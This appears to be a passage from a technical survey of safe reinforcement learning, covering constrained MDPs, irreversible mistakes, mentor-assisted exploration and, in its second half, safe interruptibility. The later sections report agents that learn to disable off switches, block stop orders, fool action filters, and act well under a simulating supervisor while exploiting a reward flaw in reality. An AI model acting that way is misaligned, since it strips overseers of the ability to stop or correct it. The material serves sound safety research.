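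$$V(N) = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_{k=1}^{N} \big(J_c(\pi_k) - d\big)\Big), \qquad V^+(N) = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \max\big(0,\; J_c(\pi_k) - d\big).$$

In $V$, safe episodes cancel unsafe ones, while $V^+$ adds up only the excesses. Suppose the limit is 40 minutes of outage a month, and the controller's policy has an expected outage of 70 minutes in January and 10 in February. Then $V$ is 0 and $V^+$ is 30. *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the general case. If half of $N$ episodes exceed the limit by 1 and the other half stay below it by 1, $V$ is 0 at the end, but $V^+$ is $N/2$.

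Cancellation is reasonable for a yearly outage budget but makes no sense for permanent damage, because a safe month doesn't restore what an unsafe one destroyed. In the earlier primal-dual example, each cycle has a 2% risk in one round and none in the next three. $V$ is 0 after each cycle, while $V^+$ grows by 1.5 percentage points per cycle.

Both definitions use the policy's *expected* cost, so even a learner with a $V^+$ of 0 can have an unlucky month with 200 minutes of outage.

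### Optimism about reward, caution about cost

A learner that always repeats its best action so far may never discover a better one. The standard remedy, *optimism*, adds a bonus to the reward estimate for each action, with larger bonuses for actions the learner has tried less often. The learner then chooses the action with the highest total. If that action yields less reward than estimated, the learner has still gained information, and the bonus shrinks.

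A learner that is optimistic about costs treats a risky action as harmless until experience shows otherwise, but one that always assumes the worst rejects every untested policy and so learns nothing.

Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, analyse an algorithm called S-OPS that uses both attitudes. The operator must supply a policy already known to be safe, such as a fixed maintenance schedule, and an upper bound $b$ on its expected cost. In each episode the learner does the following:

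1. It estimates costs and transition probabilities from its data, with error margins that shrink as the data grow.
2. It picks a candidate policy with high estimated reward from those that would meet the limit if costs were as *low* as the data allow.
3. It calculates $w$, the candidate's expected cost if costs are as *high* as the data allow.
4. If $w$ is within the limit, it runs the candidate. Otherwise it runs the known safe policy with probability $\lambda$ and the candidate with probability $1-\lambda$, where

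$$\lambda = \frac{w-d}{w-b}.$$

Suppose the limit is 40 minutes, the safe policy causes at most 30, and the candidate might cause 60. Then $\lambda$ is two thirds, and the expected outage is at most $\tfrac23 \times 30 + \tfrac13 \times 60 = 40$ minutes. Once data lower the candidate's upper bound to 45, $\lambda$ falls to one third. But if the safe policy causes up to 39 minutes, the learner can try the 60-minute candidate in only one month out of 21.

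A safe policy with a small margin therefore makes learning slow. Zuo and Stradi's algorithm, MA-OPS, first searches for a safer policy to fall back on, using the same mixing rule to stay within the limit during the search. The search ends when the algorithm has a policy whose guaranteed margin is at least half the most optimistic estimate of the best possible margin.

Let $m$ be the margin of the operator's policy and $\zeta$ the best possible margin, which is the Slater constant from the discussion of conflicting limits. The regret bound grows as $\sqrt N/m$ for S-OPS and as $\sqrt N/\zeta + 1/(m\zeta)$ for MA-OPS. With $m = 0.01$, $\zeta = 0.1$ and $N = 10{,}000$ episodes, the bounds are 10,000 for S-OPS and 2,000 for MA-OPS, ignoring constants and logarithms. If an episode can lose at most 1, the S-OPS bound is uninformative, because regret over 10,000 episodes cannot exceed 10,000 anyway.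 Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm that respects the limit in every episode can improve on the MA-OPS rate by more than logarithmic factors.

"Zero violation" here means only that, with high probability, the constraint holds on average over the random draw between the two policies. In a month when the draw selects the candidate, the expected outage may be 60 minutes.

### What the guarantees require

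Some algorithms promise only that the policy they finally return is good. Liu and colleagues distinguish *relaxed feasibility*, in which the returned policy may exceed the limit by a small amount $\varepsilon$, from *strict feasibility*, in which it may not exceed the limit at all. In both cases its reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, Liu and colleagues prove that the numbers of episodes needed are, up to constants and logarithms,

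$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2} \;\;\text{(relaxed)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2} \;\;\text{(strict)}.$$

For the web service with four states, three actions, hourly decisions, and one-day episodes, the relaxed formula gives 28,800 days, or about 79 years, when $\varepsilon$ is 10% of the maximum daily reward. If the Slater constant is also 10% of the maximum daily cost, strict feasibility takes 100 times as long. The relaxed formula matches a known lower bound for the hardest problems of this size. Real services are usually easier, and their designers already know many of the transitions, so the formulas are more useful for comparing algorithms than for planning a deployment.

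The "strict" guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. During learning, the algorithm deliberately underestimates costs, and Liu and colleagues let episodes under the cost limit offset those over it when they count violations. The algorithm then returns a policy drawn at random from all those it used while learning, including the early ones. The average cost of these policies is within the limit, but some of them may exceed it.

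Both Zuo and Stradi's result and the strict guarantee need *Slater's condition*, which requires some policy to meet the limits with room to spare. The condition fails if, for example, a contract allows exactly as much downtime as mandatory maintenance takes. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for this condition when costs are *stochastic*, meaning they come from a fixed but unknown distribution. Its algorithm, WC-OPS, needs no known safe policy, and both its regret and its $V^+$ grow as $\sqrt N$. In a small synthetic test, WC-OPS had about the same regret as an older optimistic method and clearly less violation.

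Costs can also be *adversarial*, meaning that they can change arbitrarily between episodes, for instance because an attacker chooses them. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu proved in 2009 that no learner can then keep both regret and violation growing more slowly than $N$ when regret is measured against the best fixed policy that meets the limits in hindsight. Stradi and colleagues therefore compare the learner with only a fraction $\rho/(1+\rho)$ of the best unconstrained reward, where $\rho$ is a worst-case safety margin between 0 and 1. This fraction is one fifth when $\rho = 0.25$ and reaches its maximum of one half when $\rho = 1$.

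Zhu and colleagues obtain $\sqrt N$ for both regret and $V^+$, even with adversarial costs. This doesn't seem to contradict the impossibility result, because they compare the learner only with policies that meet the limit in *every* episode. If an attack makes all normal operation too costly in a single month, the comparison can be left with only a policy that keeps the service off all the time, which is easy to match. Their algorithm, OMDPD, also needs the full table of costs after each episode, including the costs of actions it didn't take.

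| Algorithm | Costs | What the learner needs | Regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MA-OPS | Stochastic | A known safe policy with some margin | $\sqrt N$ | None in any episode |
| WC-OPS | Stochastic | No safe policy or slack | $\sqrt N$ | $\sqrt N$, without cancellation |
| WC-OPS | Adversarial | Slack, for a useful reward guarantee | $\sqrt N$ against a fraction of the best reward | $\sqrt N$, with cancellation |
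| OMDPD | Adversarial | All costs, after each episode | $\sqrt N$ against policies that never break the limit | $\sqrt N$, without cancellation |

### Learning with long actions

In an SMDP, regret has to follow the clock. Fruit and Lazaric (2017), in *Exploration-Exploitation in MDPs with Options*, define it after $n$ decisions as

$$\text{Regret}(n) = g^* \sum_{i=1}^{n} \tau_i - \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i,$$

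where $\tau_i$ and $r_i$ are the duration and reward of action $i$ and $g^*$ is the best achievable reward per unit of time. The machine that fails after 100 hours shows why. An operator who runs it to failure for ten cycles earns 8,000 in 1,500 hours. At the best rate of about 9.2 an hour, the same time would have earned about 13,800, so the regret is about 5,800. A comparison per cycle would have shown no loss.

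Fruit and Lazaric's learner is optimistic about durations as well as rewards and transitions, and its regret bound grows as $\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors. The bound is also roughly proportional to the *diameter* of the SMDP, which is the expected time the fastest policy takes to travel between the worst pair of states. If the slowest recovery is a six-hour restore, the diameter is at least six hours.

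The same analysis covers options, the multi-step actions described earlier. Fruit and Lazaric give simple cases in which a learner with a fixed set of options has provably less regret than one that chooses an action at every step, but they note that badly chosen options can make learning worse. *An Option-Dependent Analysis of Regret Minimization Algorithms in Finite-Horizon Semi-Markov Decision Processes* (2023) studies the same question for tasks with a fixed horizon.

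Learners that maximise long-run reward must also estimate the reward rate. *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (2026) warns that rare extreme outcomes can dominate the usual estimate, total reward divided by total time. If a service earns 10 an hour for 100 hours and then earns nothing during a rare 100-hour outage, the estimate drops from 10 to 5 and takes another 800 hours of normal service to reach 9.

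None of these SMDP results includes cost limits, and the literature seems to have no comparable violation bounds for constrained SMDPs. A designer who needs such a bound can divide long actions into equal steps and use the theory for MDPs, but this increases the number of steps $H$, and the episode counts above rise steeply with $H$.

### Why the guarantees fail when a mistake is permanent

All of these results assume that the learner can recover. In the episodic ones, the system resets after every episode. Fruit and Lazaric instead assume that every state can be reached from every other. If no policy leads out of a damaged state, the diameter is infinite and their regret bound is vacuous.

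*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner can't tell which is which. Suppose the web controller finds two undocumented commands, one that permanently speeds up the database and one that erases it. Whatever probabilities the controller uses to choose between them, in some version of the problem it picks the wrong one with probability at least 1/2. If the rewards are 1 and 0 per step, its expected regret over $T$ steps is then at least about $T/2$, so the expected loss per step doesn't shrink as $T$ grows. If the controller never uses either command, it also misses the improvement at every step.

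Optimism makes this worse because an optimistic learner assigns an untried command the highest value consistent with its data, so it tends to try the command early.

A known safe policy doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the cost is the probability of permanent damage, the limit is 0.5% per episode, and the safe policy carries no risk. An untested candidate might cause damage every time it runs, so $w = 1$ and the mixing rule gives $\lambda = 0.995$. The learner then tries the candidate in one episode out of 200 on average, the most the limit allows. It gets the data to reject a destructive candidate only when the damage occurs. If the candidate is destructive and nobody resets the system, the chance of destroying the system within 200 episodes is about 63%, the same lifetime risk that the 0.5% limit allowed over 200 warnings.

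Some definitions of regret hide the failure. Plaut and colleagues describe measures that compare the learner with the best policy *from the learner's current state onwards*. Once the database is gone, every action earns the same, so under these measures the controller behaves perfectly from then on.

### Exploring only where return stays possible

Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel proposed an earlier answer in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012). Their agent may explore only with policies that let it return to its starting state with at least a chosen probability. It calculates the probability of return from its current beliefs about the environment. Finding the best such policy is intractable in general, so they use a stricter condition that standard methods can handle. This condition may rule out some safe exploration, but the agent still meets the required probability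 if its beliefs are right. In one of their simulated tests, a rover explored Martian terrain and had to avoid craters it couldn't climb out of.

For the web controller, this rule permits an orderly stop and forbids deleting the only backup. But the controller needs to know something about an action's consequences before trying it. Whether the rule permits the two undocumented commands depends entirely on the beliefs the designer built in. If those beliefs are cautious, the controller never uses either command, including the one that would help.

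Because this rule limits only irreversible steps, it allows constant restarts, so the designer should combine it with a limit on outage. It also allows the controller to publish customer records, unless the state includes who has seen them.

### Asking a mentor

Plaut and colleagues give the agent another source of information. At any step, it can ask a *mentor*, who shows what they would do in the current state. This lets the agent learn that a command is dangerous without running it.

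Their result applies to *multichain* MDPs, in which some states may be unreachable from others, so one action can determine where the system spends the rest of its time. The number of states can be infinite, and nobody resets the agent. If $s_t^m$ is the state the mentor would have reached by step $t$ and $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, regret over $T$ steps is

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(s_t^m, \pi^m(s_t^m)\big) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

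Because the mentor and the agent each follow their own sequence of states, an agent that destroys the database keeps accumulating regret for as long as the mentor's service would have run. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent can make both this regret and the number of questions it asks grow more slowly than $T$.

The proof builds the agent in three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one. A run of a million one-minute steps, or just under two years, shows the sizes involved when a single number describes the state and we ignore constants and logarithms.

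Known algorithms can predict a mentor's choices with few mistakes if the mentor's rule belongs to a simple enough class and someone reveals the right answer after every step. To ask fewer questions, the agent asks at random in about 3.2% of steps and learns only from the answers. It then makes about 32 times as many mistakes, because it may repeat an error until the answer to a random question corrects it. In the example, that means about 32 mistakes in two years.

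Even one mistake can be fatal, so the agent checks each action that the predictor proposes. It acts without asking only if the mentor has chosen the same action in a recorded state within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the present one. Otherwise it treats the state as unfamiliar, asks the mentor, and does what the mentor does. Any remaining mistakes therefore happen close to states where the mentor chose the same action. If the risk changes gradually between states, each mistake adds at most about $\varepsilon$ to the chance of disaster. In the example $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, so 32 mistakes add at most about 3.2 percentage points. The agent asks about a limited number of unfamiliar states because only so many states can lie more than $\varepsilon$ apart.

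**From avoiding disaster to earning reward.** Plaut and colleagues split the regret into the loss from taking worse actions than the mentor and the loss from being in worse states. They use the previous guarantee to bound how far the agent's states can drift from the mentor's. If mistakes shift the probabilities of the agent's states by at most 3.2% in total, the agent loses at most about 3.2% of the maximum reward at each step from being in worse states. The loss from worse actions is much smaller. This stage leaves the algorithm unchanged, and the agent never needs to observe its reward.

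With longer runs, the guaranteed rates improve, because the agent can ask in a smaller fraction of steps and still use a smaller $\varepsilon$. For a state described by $n$ numbers, questions and regret both grow as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, so the fraction of steps with a question falls only as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$:

| Numbers that describe the state | Steps with a question, over a million steps | Questions per day |
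|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 46 |
| 3 | 18% | 256 |
| 10 | 53% | 768 |

Nobody on call can answer 256 questions a day. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use and suggest that existing data could greatly reduce the number of questions. For example, an operator with years of maintenance logs could enter the engineers' past decisions as answered questions.

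### Similar states and a competent mentor

The claim that each mistake adds little risk depends on *local generalisation*. If the mentor would choose $\pi^m(s')$ in state $s'$, then using that action in a nearby state $s$ must be almost as safe as the mentor's own choice there:

$$\big|\mu(s, \pi^m(s)) - \mu(s, \pi^m(s'))\big| \le L\,\lVert s - s' \rVert,$$

where $\mu(s,a)$ is the probability of avoiding disaster and $L$ is a constant. This is plausible for many measurements. If an engineer approves a restart with the disk 70% full, a restart at 71% is probably fine too.

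The assumption fails when a small difference in the data makes a large difference in risk. Two states of the web service may have identical traffic, temperature and error rates, but last night's backup succeeded in one and failed in the other. Cutting the power is a tolerable risk in the first state but could destroy data in the second. The assumption can still hold if the state description places the two states far apart, but someone has to know that backups matter and include them. If the description leaves them out, the distance between the states is zero and the agent doesn't ask for help.

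Plaut and colleagues cite a proof that avoiding disaster is impossible without this assumption, even when the mentor follows a simple rule. Their algorithm also needs exact distances between states, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and no such detector exists for complex data. The algorithm must also observe the whole state, but the web controller observes only warnings, not faults.

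The assumptions that the mentor answers every question immediately and always follows the same rule are just as strong. In practice, engineers on a rota may answer the same question differently, and the one on duty may not respond right away.

The mentor need not be perfect, but the agent's performance is guaranteed only relative to the mentor's. If an engineer's decisions carry a 0.01% daily risk of permanent damage, the chance of damage within ten years is about 31%, and an agent could run the same risk with zero regret. Plaut and colleagues mention a 2019 result by Kosoy in which the agent can eventually do better than its mentor, provided the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. That result requires a finite number of states, and the agent's regret grows in proportion to that number.

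### What the web controller may try

The theory suggests a division of the controller's actions according to what a mistake would cost:

| Action | Rule while learning |
|---|---|
| Add or remove a spare server | Try freely, while enough other servers are running |
| Stop in an orderly way and restart | Try within the outage allowance, once the engineer has checked that a restart works |
| Continue after a disk warning | Ask, unless the engineer has approved it in a very similar state |
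| Cut the power | Ask, unless the engineer has approved it in a very similar state |
| Migrate the database | Ask before starting |
| Delete the only backup | Not available to the controller |

The designer can make the familiarity check stricter than a simple distance measure. For example, an approval given when a backup existed should never apply when there is none, however similar the other readings are. The engineer can also reduce questions by approving a range instead of a single case, such as "continue if the backup is less than an hour old and the error rate is below 1%".

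The proof by Plaut and colleagues does not cover unanswered questions, so the designer has to decide what the controller does when no one replies. For an optional action, such as a migration, the controller should leave the system as it is and ask again later. It must not treat silence as approval or record the state as familiar.

A disk warning is harder because waiting is risky. If every minute carries a 5% chance of damage, ten minutes of waiting carry a 40% chance. The controller should therefore stop the service in an orderly way first and ask the engineer while it is off, because the engineer can reverse a stop but not the loss of the database. This reduces uptime. An engineer who takes half an hour to answer uses up most of a 40-minute monthly downtime allowance, so an operator who wants both safety and availability needs a second person on call. If the allowance has already run out,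 the controller should still stop the service, since preventing permanent damage takes priority over avoiding an outage.

Before a long action such as a migration, the controller should ask the engineer to remain reachable until it ends. If the engineer stops responding halfway through and something unfamiliar happens, the controller should continue to the next safe point and wait. It can keep using existing approvals in similar states, but it should not try anything new until someone answers.

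## How learning algorithms respond to being interrupted

An engineer supervising a controller as it learns on a live service will sometimes have to override it. A controller that uses reinforcement learning also learns from these overrides. If they reduce its reward, it may learn to avoid the conditions in which they happen, or to block the engineer's orders.

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. On half of its trips outside, it rains and a person shuts the robot down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Ignoring the walk, a trip outside is worth 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay in and sort, although its designer considers the boxes outside more important.

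The web controller can run into the same problem. Suppose it earns 0.9 for each minute in ordinary mode. It can also switch on a fast mode, which lasts two minutes and earns 1 per minute. The engineer is still testing this mode and, half the time, pauses it for the second minute, which then earns 0. At a discount factor of 0.9 per minute, always using ordinary mode is worth 9. Always using fast mode is worth 10 without the pauses but only about 7.6 with them.

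A controller that takes the pauses into account therefore avoids fast mode, and may keep avoiding it after the tests end. Blocking the engineer's orders would raise the value of running the service from 9 to 10, so the controller would also gain from a command that blocks them if the penalty for using it were less than 1.

### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy. If $\pi$ is the agent's own policy, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ becomes

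$$\mathrm{INT}^\theta(\pi)(a \mid s) = \theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}(a \mid s) + \big(1-\theta_t I(s)\big)\,\pi(a \mid s).$$

Here $I(s)$ is the rule for when to interrupt, and $\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}$ is the policy, such as "pause", that takes over during an interruption. The factor $\theta_t$ is the probability that the agent obeys at step $t$ when the rule calls for an interruption.

An agent is *safely interruptible* if, for every $I$ and $\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}$, some sequence $\theta_t$ that rises to 1 lets its learned policy $\pi_t$ become as good as the best policy for the uninterrupted task:

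$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\big[V^*(s_t) - V^{\pi_t}(s_t)\big] = 0.$$

The states $s_t$ are those the interrupted agent reaches, but both values assume that nobody will interrupt it again. In the example, the controller must eventually prefer fast mode. It then has no reason to avoid or seek the engineer's pauses.

The probability $\theta_t$ starts below 1 because the agent has to try an action to learn its value. If the engineer paused fast mode every time, the controller would never learn what an unpaused second minute earns. One schedule that satisfies the proof's conditions sets the chance of a random exploratory action to $c/\log t$ and $\theta_t$ to $1 - c'/\log t$, where $c$ and $c'$ are constants between 0 and 1. With $c' = 1$, a controller that decides once a minute would still ignore about 7% of stop orders after a million steps, or nearly two years.

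Few operators would accept a controller that ignores some of their orders at first. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that schedules that phase in obedience slowly guard against an operator who tries to interrupt at every step. If an engineer pauses only some of the fast-mode minutes, the controller can learn from the rest, so the designer can make it obey every order from the start.

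### Why Q-learning qualifies and Sarsa does not

*Sarsa* is a close relative of Q-learning. The targets of their updates differ only in how they value the next state $s'$:

| Algorithm | Target | Next action in the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ | The best one, according to the table |
| Sarsa | $r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{t+1})$ | The one the agent actually carries out |
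| Safe Sarsa | $r + \gamma\, Q(s', \tilde a)$ | One drawn from the agent's own policy, ignoring any interruption |

Suppose the controller has just switched on fast mode and the engineer pauses it. Q-learning bases its estimate for the switch on the value of continuing, because that is the best action in the second minute. The pause lowers only the estimate for pausing. The estimate for switching on fast mode therefore converges to 10, compared with 9.9 for running a minute of ordinary mode first, so the controller keeps choosing fast mode.

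Half the time, Sarsa uses the value of the pause to update its estimate for the switch. Its estimates settle at about 8.7 for fast mode and 9 for ordinary mode, so it avoids fast mode. With these rewards, it avoids fast mode whenever the engineer pauses more than about 21% of the second minutes.

Safe Sarsa, a corrected version of Sarsa by Orseau and Armstrong, draws an action from the agent's own policy only for the calculation. Orseau and Armstrong prove that both Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are safely interruptible if there are finitely many states, every state can be reached from every other, and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The second condition rules out permanent damage, as it did in the regret bounds for learning with long actions.

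The proof also requires that the interruption appear as an action in the learner's data. If the engineer kills the controller's process and the data contain only a transition from "running" to "off", Q-learning treats the stop as a property of the environment. When a stop order had a 5% chance of arriving at each step, running was worth 6.9 instead of 10. Q-learning would converge to 6.9, and the controller would again gain by blocking the order.

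The "stop order pending" entry that lets a long action end early can cause the same problem. If the controller obeys every order, it never tries continuing while one is pending. If its estimate for that untried action stays at 0, states with a pending order look worse, and Q-learning also values fast mode at about 8.7 and avoids it. The value estimates should therefore not depend on this entry, which only the stop mechanism should read.

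### When the executed action differs from the chosen one

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, treat interruptions as one case of the *modified-action MDP*. This model adds to an ordinary MDP a function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, which gives the probability that the system executes action $a$ in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. An engineer's override, an action filter and a faulty motor all fit this model. Because $P_A$ can depend on the whole policy, the model also covers a supervisor who simulates the agent before letting it act.

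An agent can avoid such modifications by moving to states where they are rarer, for example by hiding from the supervisor or disabling its off switch. It can also change its choices so that they don't trigger a modification. Langlois and Everitt cite a 2018 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to fool a learned action filter.

| Algorithm | What it converges to | Response to modifications |
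|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best policy for the unmodified task | Ignores them |
| Safe Sarsa | The best policy for the unmodified task | Ignores them |
| Standard Sarsa | If it settles, a policy that allows for later modifications but not for one at the present step | Avoids states where they happen |
| Evolution strategies | The policy that earns most under the modifications, or a local optimum | Avoids those states and avoids triggering modifications |
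| Policy gradient | No general result | Not safely interruptible in its standard form |

Researchers had explained the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa by whether an algorithm is *on-policy*, meaning that it learns the value of the policy it is following. Safe Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores modifications, so this explanation fails. The difference depends on which next action the learning target uses. Evolution strategies have no such target. They try variants of a whole policy and favour those with the highest total reward, so avoiding interruptions by any means counts in a variant's favour.

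Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, and the theory covers them least. REINFORCE, the simplest, makes an executed action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed. If the engineer supplied the action, REINFORCE still updates the policy as if the policy had chosen it. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE and other algorithms on a small problem with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, where the system favoured whichever actions the policy made unlikely. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always chose the first action and had an expected reward of −0.46. Evolution strategies exploited the system's preference for unlikely actions and reached 0.55. REINFORCE split its choices between the first two actions and did worst, at −0.54.

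### Gridworld experiments

The standard test comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small grids on which an agent moves one cell at a time. In the off-switch environment, the agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching the goal. Episodes last at most 100 steps. The route leads through a cell where the agent has a 50% chance of being held until the episode ends. The agent can take a detour to press a button that disables this interruption.

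*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) describes a direct route of 8 steps and a detour of 12. An uninterrupted agent therefore earns 42 on the direct route, but an agent that doesn't press the button averages about −29 because an interrupted episode carries a penalty of 100. Taking the detour to press the button reliably earns 38.

Langlois and Everitt ran this test, treating interruptions as modifications of the agent's actions, and added two others. In the second test, the agent moves through a grid containing a bottle of whisky. Drinking it earns a small reward but makes 90% of later moves random. In the third, the agent chooses between a real task and a simulated one, and each choice has a 10% chance of leading to the other task. Completing the task honestly earns 2 in reality and 0 in simulation, and exploiting a flaw in the reward adds 1 in either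 case. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor simulates it. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a reward of −3.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky | Behaviour under the supervisor | Expected reward there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Chooses reality, exploits in both | −2.6 |
| Safe Sarsa | No | Yes | Chooses reality, exploits in both | −2.6 |
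| Standard Sarsa | Yes | No | Chooses simulation, exploits in both | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No | Chooses reality, exploits only there | 2.7 |

The last column follows from the task's rewards. An agent that chose reality and completed the task honestly would earn 1.8. In the supervisor test, all 100 training runs of each algorithm produced the same policy. The off-switch results were slightly less consistent because individual runs of Safe Sarsa fluctuated between leaving the switch alone and disabling it, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to a fixed learning rate.

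Evolution strategies earned the most reward by behaving well in simulation and exploiting the flawed reward in the real environment. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning's low reward arguably preferable, because the supervisor catches the agent and so discovers the flaw.

The whisky results show the drawback of ignoring modifications, since an agent that ignores overrides also ignores damage to its own controls. The designer can make the agent treat the two cases differently by choosing which action to record in the training data. When the engineer overrides the web controller, the data should contain the executed action, so that Q-learning ignores the override. When an overloaded server drops a command, the data should contain the chosen action, so that Q-learning learns to avoid overloading the server.

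### Several learners at once

El Mhamdi and colleagues describe two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam's in front and Bob's behind. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare brake when Bob's car is too close. Bob's car can therefore learn to tailgate. Nobody interrupts Bob's car, so making it safely interruptible on its own doesn't prevent this.

One proposed condition for groups of learners is that, given the current estimates, state and action, the next update must not depend on how often operators succeed in interrupting. Q-learners meet this condition if they observe every agent's action and keep exploring, but not if they see only their own actions. For example, if two agents each earn 1 whenever they pick the same number, and an operator often forces the second to pick 1, the first earns less for picking 0. If it sees only its own actions,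 it cannot tell that the interruptions are the reason.

The remedy is to tell every agent when any agent has been interrupted and to discard the interrupted steps from the training data. This works if the decision to interrupt depends only on the situation before the step, but engineers often react to the outcome. If a restart fails 10% of the time and the engineer interrupts after half the failures, discarding those cases lowers the apparent failure rate to about 5%.

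### A simulated continuation

In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) change what the agent observes and leave its learning rule alone. When someone presses the stop button, the robot halts, but the agent's sensors and commands switch to a simulation in which it continues to work and earn reward. After the interruption, a frozen copy of the agent steers the robot back to work while the original keeps learning in the simulation. The original regains control only when the robot reaches a state with the highest reward seen so far.

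In one test, a Q-learning agent earned 10 per step in a work cell and −1 elsewhere, over trials of 1,000 steps. A simulated person pressed a button about 50 times per trial, and each time someone steered the robot away from its work.

| Condition | Reward the agent received | Disabled the button |
|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 9,967 | No |
| Interruptions only after training | 5,655 | No |
| Interruptions during training | 9,945 | Yes |
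| Simulated continuation with gradual return | 9,967 | No |
| Simulated continuation with immediate return | 9,758 | No |

The third row seems to contradict the proof that Q-learning is safely interruptible. This is probably because the data did not record the remote-controlled movements as the agent's own actions, so the agent learned that the button reduces reward. Disabling the button lost the agent only 22 points.

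The gradual return matters too. In a slightly different layout with no penalty outside the work cell, the agent with immediate return always disabled the button, while the one with gradual return never did.

The 9,967 points in the fourth row include points for simulated work. The robot spent 263 steps away from the work cell, and at 11 points per step its real total was about 7,074. The method also depends on a simulation that the agent can't tell from reality. If work is easier in the simulation, the agent may learn to seek interruption. Riedl and Harrison offer no general proof, and they exclude agents that can inspect or change their own code. For a web service, replaying old traffic would not be an adequate simulation, because users' later requests depend on how the controller handled the earlier ones.

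### Deep networks and language models

These positive results all come from proofs about agents that store values in a table or from experiments on tiny grids. Leike and colleagues also tested two deep reinforcement learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, and neither did well on the group of safety tests that includes the off switch. El Mhamdi and colleagues leave neural networks to future work and warn that a network may overfit to the states that interruptions push it into.

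Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, have since run the off-switch test on language models. They gave four models from 2025 a text version of the grid without explaining the rules or the goal. The safety score counts reward only in uninterrupted episodes, with a maximum of about 40. GPT-4.1-mini scored −46 and GPT-5-mini −18, while two versions of Qwen3-235B scored 30 and 41.

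The high scores were accidental. Qwen3 treated the interruption cell as an object to collect and walked straight into it. When the environment stopped it, it treated the interruption as a successful pickup. The low scores are probably not good evidence of resistance to shutdown either, because an agent that wanders for all 50 permitted steps scores −50. An agent that always pressed the button would score 38, almost as much as one that never did. Evaluations using this test should therefore count button presses as well as reward.

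Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models by reinforcement learning, but not on the off-switch task. Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether a language-model agent learns to avoid interruptions when it is interrupted many times in training. The proofs for Q-learning give little reassurance, because developers train most of these agents with policy-gradient methods.

Other recent work uses "interruptible" in a different sense. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests whether web agents adapt when a user adds, revises or withdraws a request, and finds that even capable ones often continue with outdated assumptions. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) finds that interrupted models sometimes give wrong answers with high confidence. These failures could leave a job in a bad state after a stop order, but they don't show that a model has learned to avoid such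 orders. *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (2025) trains dialogue agents to resist misleading interventions. This resistance is useful in a discussion, but an agent should not resist its overseer's stop orders.

*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) is closer to the original problem. It studies drones and names research on modified actions as its closest formal model. Its recurrent networks carry a memory from step to step, so an override can affect later decisions through that memory even if the learning rule ignores the override.

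### What safe interruptibility leaves out

Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has already chosen the right reward. If the engineer pauses fast mode because it corrupts data, a safely interruptible controller will keep switching it on, however often the engineer intervenes. To prevent this, the engineer has to change the reward or remove the action.

Ignoring interruptions is also wrong when they are scheduled. A controller that knows it will be stopped at 2 a.m. shouldn't start a six-hour restore at 1:55. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

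A safely interruptible agent has no reason to protect its off switch, either. In the off-switch grid, the Q-learning agent leaves the button alone only because reaching it takes four extra steps. If the button lay on the shortest route, the agent would disable it in passing. Similarly, the web controller might kill the process that receives stop orders because this frees memory. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets a higher standard, under which the agent must be unable to tamper with the mechanisms for stopping it. It advises developers to build these mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop.

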